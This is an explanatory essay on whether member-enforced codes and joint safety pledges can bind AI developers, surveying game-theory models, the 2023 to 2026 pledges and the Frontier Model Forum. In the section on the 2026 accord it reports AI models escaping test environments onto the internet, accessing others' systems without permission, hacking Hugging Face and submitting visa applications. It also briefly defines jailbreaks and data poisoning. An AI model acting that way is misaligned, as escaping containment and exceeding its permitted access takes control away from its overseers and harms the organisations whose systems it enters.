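# Member-enforced industry codes and whether they can bind AI developers

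## What makes a promise among competitors binding

A member-enforced code is a set of rules that several firms in one industry agree on and that they, or a body they run, can enforce by penalising members. Payment card networks, nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have all had such codes. Since 2023, rival developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several joint public pledges on safety, but such pledges need not carry a penalty for breaking them. Whether a pledge changes a firm's conduct depends largely on what the firm would gain and lose by breaking it.

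### Why a firm that favours caution may still cut corners

Suppose five companies make the same dangerous product, and all would rather everyone tested it thoroughly than nobody did. Testing takes time, so a company that tests while its rivals do not loses customers to them and makes the world only a little safer. If its rivals do test, it can get ahead by skipping the tests, which adds only a little to the danger. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, regardless of what the others do, so all five skip them and end up with a result they like less than if everyone had tested.

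Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the problem among AI companies as a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company has an incentive to spend less on responsible development so it can move faster. The paper adds that some collective action problems are best left unsolved. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but benefits buyers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. A race that pushes safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer benefits no comparable group.

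Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this reasoning in February 2026 when it withdrew its own promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. In the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing, but it is also the one the theory predicts.

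Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for the temptation to race. Three laboratories share one risk of catastrophe and compete for one commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly danger summed over the whole period) by at least 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to offset the ordinary preference for earlier income. A racing lab requires a further 0.005 because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and about 0.075 more because arriving early improves its odds of winning the prize.

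These figures come from a scenario in which development at full speed ends in catastrophe three times out of four. If Gan sets that chance at one in four, the racing lab's threshold falls from 33 times the common one to about seven times. In the first scenario, if one lab slows to the jointly best pace, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas if all three do, it falls to 6. A pledge alone to keep that pace would not last, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

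### Free riders and clubs

A firm that follows a shared code does not fall behind if its rivals follow it too. But a firm can free-ride by signing the code, enjoying the good reputation it brings, and skipping the costly parts. It can even free-ride without signing, since, as Nash observes in a chapter for the US National Academies, firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association without joining. When something goes wrong, the damage often falls on the whole industry, so the careless firm bears only part of it. Lenox (2004) treats this shared damage as the root of the problem in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

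*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of a safety code among American chemical makers, describes two ways a code without penalties can fail. Firms with poor records join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members adopt the outward form of the rules without making the effort to follow them (moral hazard). Membership then becomes a "smoke screen", hiding differences between firms that customers, investors or regulators could otherwise have acted on. On this account, an unenforced code can leave outsiders worse informed than they would be with no code.

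King and Lenox also present the case of scholars who think formal penalties are less necessary. These scholars argue that executives dislike embarrassment in front of their peers, regular meetings spread shared norms, and a code can pass on practices that save a firm money. The last point is true but does not help much, since firms need no enforcement to follow a rule that saves them money. The evidence from the chemical makers on embarrassment and norms was discouraging, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

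*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains why firms join costly codes using the economic theory of clubs, which goes back to James Buchanan in 1965. A club good is something that many people can use at once but from which its provider can exclude those who do not pay, such as a toll road. For members of a voluntary environmental programme, the expense is mostly that of following its rules. In return they get a benefit that the programme can deny to outsiders, usually the use of its name. Stricter rules make the name more valuable but deter firms from joining, and a name that every firm carries does not set any of them apart. Members are also tempted to use the name without following the rules, so a programme needs outside audits, disclosure of results, and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Their earlier study of about 3,700 American facilities, *Green Clubs and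 Voluntary Governance*, found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations. They partly credited the standard's third-party audits, though they had no direct evidence of the mechanism. Many programmes lack such audits or make little use of them. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared more than 400 programmes, found that their rules varied widely and that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk. A group can also withhold things other than a good name, and industries differ in what else their members stand to lose.

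### The compliance condition

Enforcement has four parts: a rule clear enough to break, a way to detect a breach, a body willing to punish it, and a penalty that costs the firm more than the breach earns. For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, they combine into one condition. The firm complies if

p × q × L > g

where p is the chance that others detect the breach, q the chance that punishment follows once they have detected it, L the firm's loss if they punish it, and g its gain from the breach. The left side is the loss that the firm should expect on average. The clarity of the rule has no letter of its own because it works through p and q. Nobody can catch a firm breaking a promise to "test responsibly", and a firm that stands accused of it can always argue. Because p, q and L multiply, a zero in any of them makes the whole product zero, however large the others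 are.

The following example, with invented figures, shows how the condition can fail. A developer and its rivals have promised not to sell any new model until outside testers have spent two months on it. Releasing at once would earn the developer an extra $200 million a month, so g, its gain from breaking the promise, is $400 million. The rivals have an even chance of finding out. The penalty under the code is expulsion, which would cost the developer $1 billion in contracts with customers who buy only from members. But the group has never expelled anyone, several members have bent the same rule, and some do business with the offender, so the chance of punishment after detection is one in ten. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the $400 million gain, so the developer releases early.

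| Invented case | p | q | L | Expected loss | Result, with g at $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $50 million | Breach pays |
| Detection certain | 1 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million | Breach pays |
| Penalty doubled | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2 billion | $100 million | Breach pays |
| Punishment likely | 0.5 | 0.9 | $1 billion | $450 million | Compliance pays |

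This code fails because q, the chance of punishment, is too low. Raising q above 0.8 would be enough to make the code binding. Perfect detection alone would not be enough, and a higher penalty alone would have to exceed $8 billion.

Codes that competitors run themselves are prone to a low q. A member that punishes another loses business and goodwill, while everyone benefits from a well-kept code, so each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Outside pressure can help. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* says that effective programmes discipline their members by drawing on the coercive power of nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

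Slow detection can undermine a code, just as a low chance of detection can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race or hold their capabilities to the level that safety research has made safe. The only penalty is that a firm that discovers its rival racing starts racing too. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, a cheat gains a lead during the delay and keeps it after the rival responds. When racing carries little danger, no delay is short enough to sustain restraint. At moderate danger, restraint survives only if the delay stays below a definite limit. When the danger is high enough, fear of disaster can sustain restraint however long the delay. Mutual racing remains a possible outcome in all three cases. In the middle case the threat to race is credible, because a firm that finds its rival racing does best by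 racing too, but carrying it out exposes both firms to the disaster they were trying to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies.

Industry codes use several devices to raise these terms. In a shared audit, peers or an auditor the group accepts inspect a member, and the group can act on the result, which raises p. Expulsion supplies L, because the expelled member loses whatever membership gave access to. In a liability pool, members jointly pay for damage that any one of them causes, which gives each a reason to watch the others. A pool is of limited use against the very worst harms, since there may be nobody left to collect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that enforcement would fail after an existential event but holds that private liability would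 still deter firms beforehand. That is hard to accept unless firms pay something in advance, as they do with an insurance premium.

### A race in which players may commit themselves

The compliance condition applies to a firm that has already signed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when firms can also decline to sign.

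The model starts with a race between two developers for a large prize, B, which takes W rounds on average to reach at normal speed. A developer that plays safe bears a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. One that plays unsafe avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. Higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation.

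When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, two safe players share the prize and earn B/2W each per round. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast, so each expects (1 − r)sB/2W. The pair therefore does better by playing safe whenever r is above 1 − 1/s, which is one third if unsafe play is one and a half times as fast. But a lone unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and expects (1 − r)sB/W, while the opponent gets no share of it. Because of this advantage, imitation favours safety only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent at the same speed. The players face a dilemma when r is between 33 and 78 per cent, because both would be better off playing safe but imitation leads them towards unsafe play.

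Han and colleagues then let the players agree beforehand to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and only a player who accepts and then cheats is punished, by losing speed. Either the other player imposes this punishment, giving up some of its own speed to do so, or an outside institution does. A player can refuse to sign and take risks openly without being punished. It can also sign and cheat, or sign and comply but leave the punishing to others, free riding on their enforcement.

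In simulations by Han and colleagues, the outcome suits each risk zone. When the risk of disaster is low, players who openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who sign, comply and punish cheats dominate, and at higher risk safe play prevails without any agreement. Sanctions by an institution produce much the same pattern. Punishing every unsafe player, whether or not they signed, works less well because it also suppresses risk-taking at low risk, where both players gain from it, a problem the paper calls over-regulation.

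Whether a promise binds depends largely on the size of the sanction. In the main simulations, unsafe play has a speed of 1.5 and the sanction subtracts 1, so a cheat moves at half the speed of an honest player. If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher still moves faster than the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops, and players who sign and cheat can survive in the population. In the compliance condition, Han and colleagues set p at 1, since partners always see a breach, and make L large enough to cancel g directly. They say less about how real companies could slow a rival down, suggesting only legal contracts and damage to the rival's reputation.

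Two more assumptions matter for AI. In the model, a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings and harms nobody else, so the finding that risk-taking is best left alone at low risk doesn't account for harm to the public. Gan's model, where a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake, fits the fears behind safety pledges better. The model also pairs players from a population of 100 who copy whoever does well, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to give the same qualitative results, but they leave agreements among more than two players to future work.

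In a related game, people gave less weight to expected losses than the compliance condition assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves also increased that player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind. This pattern came from an analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, and company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment. If the pattern does hold for companies,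 a code's members need to see one another complying, because one visible breach may prompt others even where the penalty is large.

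## Joint safety pledges by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Leading AI developers signed four joint safety pledges between July 2023 and December 2026. They made two at the White House and one at a summit in Seoul, and the fourth grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking any of them. The pledges differ in how precisely they describe a breach and in who would learn of one.

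### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have their own staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four covered marking AI-generated content, publicly reporting what models can and cannot do, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

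As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It therefore didn't cover a company's new model if that model fell just short of its rivals' best. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best instead, so it also covered companies that trailed the leaders. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulation of the same issues came into force.

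The White House created no way to monitor the promises or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. It said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Donald Trump later rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

### How the companies scored

Many of the promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. To score them, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text worth one point or nothing. The commitment on harms to society, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, manually and with a supplementary AI search tool,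 and gave a company the point for an indicator if they found sufficient evidence.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (about 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (about four). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones. Membership may have encouraged companies to keep their promises, or companies with large safety teams may have joined first. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

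Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. Low scores are also least conclusive in this area, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

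All the scores record what companies disclosed, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to disclose anything. A company therefore scored zero on any promise it kept without saying so, and could have scored a point for publishing a good policy that it then ignored. The scores also have no baseline, so they do not show which of these steps the companies would have taken without signing.

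The study is a good measure of how hard it would be to detect a breach. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers who had reviewed hundreds of documents could not confirm compliance in nearly half of the 480 cases. The chance of detection, p in the compliance condition, was low even for an unusually diligent outsider. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit the promises to each kind of company, and require something the public can check, such as a report six months after signing.

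### Seoul and the promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The group was more international than the one at the White House. It included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

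Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not do this, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As written, this promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, since it could require a company to abandon a product. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so it could keep the promise by setting the thresholds high.

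The duty to publish a framework was easy to check. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. The pledge imposed no penalty on the other eight. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the pledge did not appoint anyone to decide who was right.

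### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published a policy of the same general kind in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In April 2025, however, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

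When Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026, it gave reasons besides the futility of pausing alone. It said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strongest protections, such as security against state-backed thieves, were very hard for one company to achieve. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

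Critics replied that the company had removed the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. A promise to pause restrains a company only when it would lose something by pausing, and it would lose the most when rivals are close behind. If the company excuses itself in that situation, its promise covers only the cases where it would lose little.

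Anthropic's argument about its rivals is still somewhat persuasive, because in Gan's model, too, one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger far less than a joint slowdown would. However, this episode is only one case.

By February 2026 Anthropic's main American rivals had all signed the Seoul pledge, promising to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. If Anthropic had expected them to honour that promise, it would have had less reason to fear pausing alone. Its decision suggests that it put little weight on their signatures. Anthropic also did not need the consent of any rival or regulator to make the change.

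### The White House accord of September 2026

Pressure for a new agreement grew over the summer of 2026. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball traces the push for safety measures to an OpenAI system's hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Several developers were also calling for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal.

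On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

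It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
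2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. Calls for a slower pace preceded the agreement, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets a point at which it must stop. An agreement among competitors to slow down would have carried antitrust risk.

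The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company designs those controls and decides what they are meant to do, so a developer could adopt a lax standard for monitoring its models, meet it, and receive a favourable report.

The clause on auditors uses the word "independent" twice, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define it. The accord also does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review them, or it could agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Two companies could therefore satisfy the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the quoted wording supports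 her claim that "independent" is undefined.

According to Mascellino's summary of the accord, the auditors report to the board committee; the summary mentions no other recipient. If so, rivals, customers and the government would learn of a failed audit only if the company disclosed it or somebody leaked it. Unlike in a shared audit, only the audited company's own directors could act on the result, and they share its interest in releasing the product.

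### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord therefore lacks most of what makes an agreement binding in the ordinary sense: someone who can declare a breach, and a consequence that follows. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Either might harm the company, but neither follows from a rule that would let the company predict it.

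Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models, but that when somebody misused one, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. The threat was against misuse, so a company that never hired an auditor would have little to fear from it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), written before the accord, compares six systems for governing AI. Rost judged their accountability by three conditions: outsiders can observe conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. He described voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design of the six, yet the one that governs the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the accord plainly fails all three conditions for anyone outside the company,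 since the company's board committee does all the observing, questioning and correcting.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the dangers, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Amodei said that if the companies worked with the president they could "win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

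### The first deadlines

The administration soon set up a Super Intelligence Force to follow up the accord. In early October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, among its leaders, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. A State Department spokesman said that a model from Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, had submitted visa applications during a test. In its first action, the task force then told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them.

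The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They adopted a charter on 15 October, which gave them until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on designing a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it remained unclear what the leaders would do about the conduct they had warned against.

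The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it had taken over. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee was looser. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance.

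Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting does add some heft, because from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor, and a signatory that doesn't answer will find it hard to explain why. Missing the deadline would be much easier to detect than most breaches of the 2023 commitments. However, the quality of the audit will remain hidden, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

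LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the dates binding, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing the dates, so the two descriptions differ little in practice.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several of these companies signed a fourth pledge in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

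The ten principles are broader than the accord. They call for AI that serves people, protects the environment, remains under human control, and is "safe, honest and transparent by design". They also include prudence, fairness and human dignity. A company would find it hard to disagree with any of these, and an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to be prudent. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

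| Pledge | Signatories | Who checks compliance | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, later 16 | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Each company, against its own thresholds | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An auditor each company hires, reporting to its board | None announced |
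| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Nobody announced | None announced |

Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed all four pledges. They may have done so out of conviction, but a company that expects no penalty for breaking a pledge also has little reason to refuse to sign it.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Companies can agree pledges quickly, which is an advantage in a field that changes so fast. Negotiators settled the Dumfries House Principles in about two months, while the US Congress was still deadlocked on AI in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. A voluntary scheme also lets companies try different methods before lawmakers require one. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, add that it can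 free companies to pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and can apply across countries with different legal systems.

Pledges may also spread norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, which is some evidence of this, and the regular meetings under the 2026 accord could eventually produce common standards. But competitors copied the form of Anthropic's policy more readily than they bound themselves to stop, and the chemical makers that King and Lenox studied show that firms can meet, agree on norms and still neglect them.

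A better argument is that voluntary practice can become law. The Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but nobody could enforce the promise. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The act's findings describe the frameworks as an established practice among the major developers. Companies still write their own frameworks and may revise them if they publish a justification, so the weakness of self-chosen thresholds remains.

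The 2026 accord allows for the same development at national level, since its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering this. Duball, however, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. A pledge can also delay a law, because politicians can cite it instead of legislating. The threat of legislation may grow when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which would give the companies more reason to make the accord work.

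Finally, a public promise can expose a company to a claim of deception. The FTC may act against companies that mislead consumers, and if a company announced an external audit but never commissioned one, evidence could show that its statement was false. Even a voluntary pledge therefore has a possible government backstop, though not a strong one. For a first offence the commission usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys, and Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Its chairman also helps to lead the task force that negotiated the December deadlines, so he knows exactly what the companies promised but has a stake in the accord's success.

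Liability for broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing the accord would see little legal risk in a duty to "empower an internal team", and more in a duty to hire an auditor by 31 December. A company that says only that it "will aim" to convene its board committee can miss the date and still claim that it tried.

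## Two consortia that AI developers already belong to

None of the joint pledges created a body that could enforce it, but many of the companies that signed them already belong to organisations with boards, staff and regular meetings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make up the Frontier Model Forum, which works on severe risks from advanced AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft have also been members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which sets standards for how technology companies respond when governments demand users' data or try to restrict what users say. GNI requires its member companies to undergo independent assessments and can expel them, while the Forum has published no rule that would let it do either.

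### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six members. xAI is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. The Forum's membership differs from the group that signed the White House accord in September 2026, which included Nvidia and xAI but not Amazon or Microsoft.

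The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year, so a company can trail the leaders and still qualify. The company must also have a record on safety: published guidelines for assessing and reducing severe risks, support for outside research, and a review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also promise to help fund and take part in the Forum's work for at least three years.

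The Forum's safety condition resembles the joint pledges, except that the Forum can turn away a company that fails it. But the condition applies to companies seeking to join, and the Forum describes no later check. It is also easy to meet, because a member's review process only has to be able to delay a release. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, and it was still a member in June. Its new policy still provides for a delay in some circumstances, which is probably enough to meet the condition.

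The members also govern the Forum. Its board consists of one representative from each of the six companies. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows that most of them work on policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. In a launch announcement that Anthropic published in 2023, the founders promised an advisory board to guide the Forum's strategy. The Forum's *Our mission* page still promised one in 2024 but no longer did by September 2026.

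Members' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That is enough for workshops and technical papers, but it would cover little of the cost of inspecting six of the largest AI developers in the world.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership page does not mention suspension or expulsion. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed dozens of briefs, reports and public comments, but no bylaws or disciplinary code. The Forum may be able to expel members under private bylaws. Members would know about this power, so it could still deter them, but customers and regulators would have no reason to rely on it.

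### How members warn one another

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Its staff had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

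Suppose researchers at one member find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and suspect that it also works on rivals' models. They can share it only if it falls into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and what methods they use.
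- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hacking into systems or acting autonomously.

The jailbreak is a vulnerability, so the company may share it confidentially with the other members, but with no one else. The recipients may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may, for example, strengthen their own defences, write a new safety test, or generate training examples that fix the vulnerability. They may not use it to make a product more attractive to customers. The Forum says it built the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

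Sharing is voluntary at every step. Unlike credit bureaus, the Forum has published no rule that members must contribute information to receive it, so a member could apparently receive every warning without sharing any.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or how many contributed, so an outsider cannot tell whether all six use the channel or two of them supply most of the information.

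In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's outputs without permission. Meserole told Congress that, because of antitrust concerns, members had taken a conservative approach to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

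The agreement probably makes the members' models safer, but it does little to enforce a code. Members tell one another about attackers and flaws. A company could still report every jailbreak it found while skipping the safety tests it had promised to run. The agreement therefore hardly raises the chance of detecting a broken promise, which is part of the compliance condition.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less information if they fear that doing so will expose them to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Its members have an interest in avoiding penalties, but the argument is plausible. If the Forum punished companies for what they disclosed, they would soon disclose less. An enforcer would therefore do better to gather its evidence independently, for example by inspecting members or testing their models.

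### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried something closer to inspection. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings in August. Each relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models so that they would not interfere with the tests.

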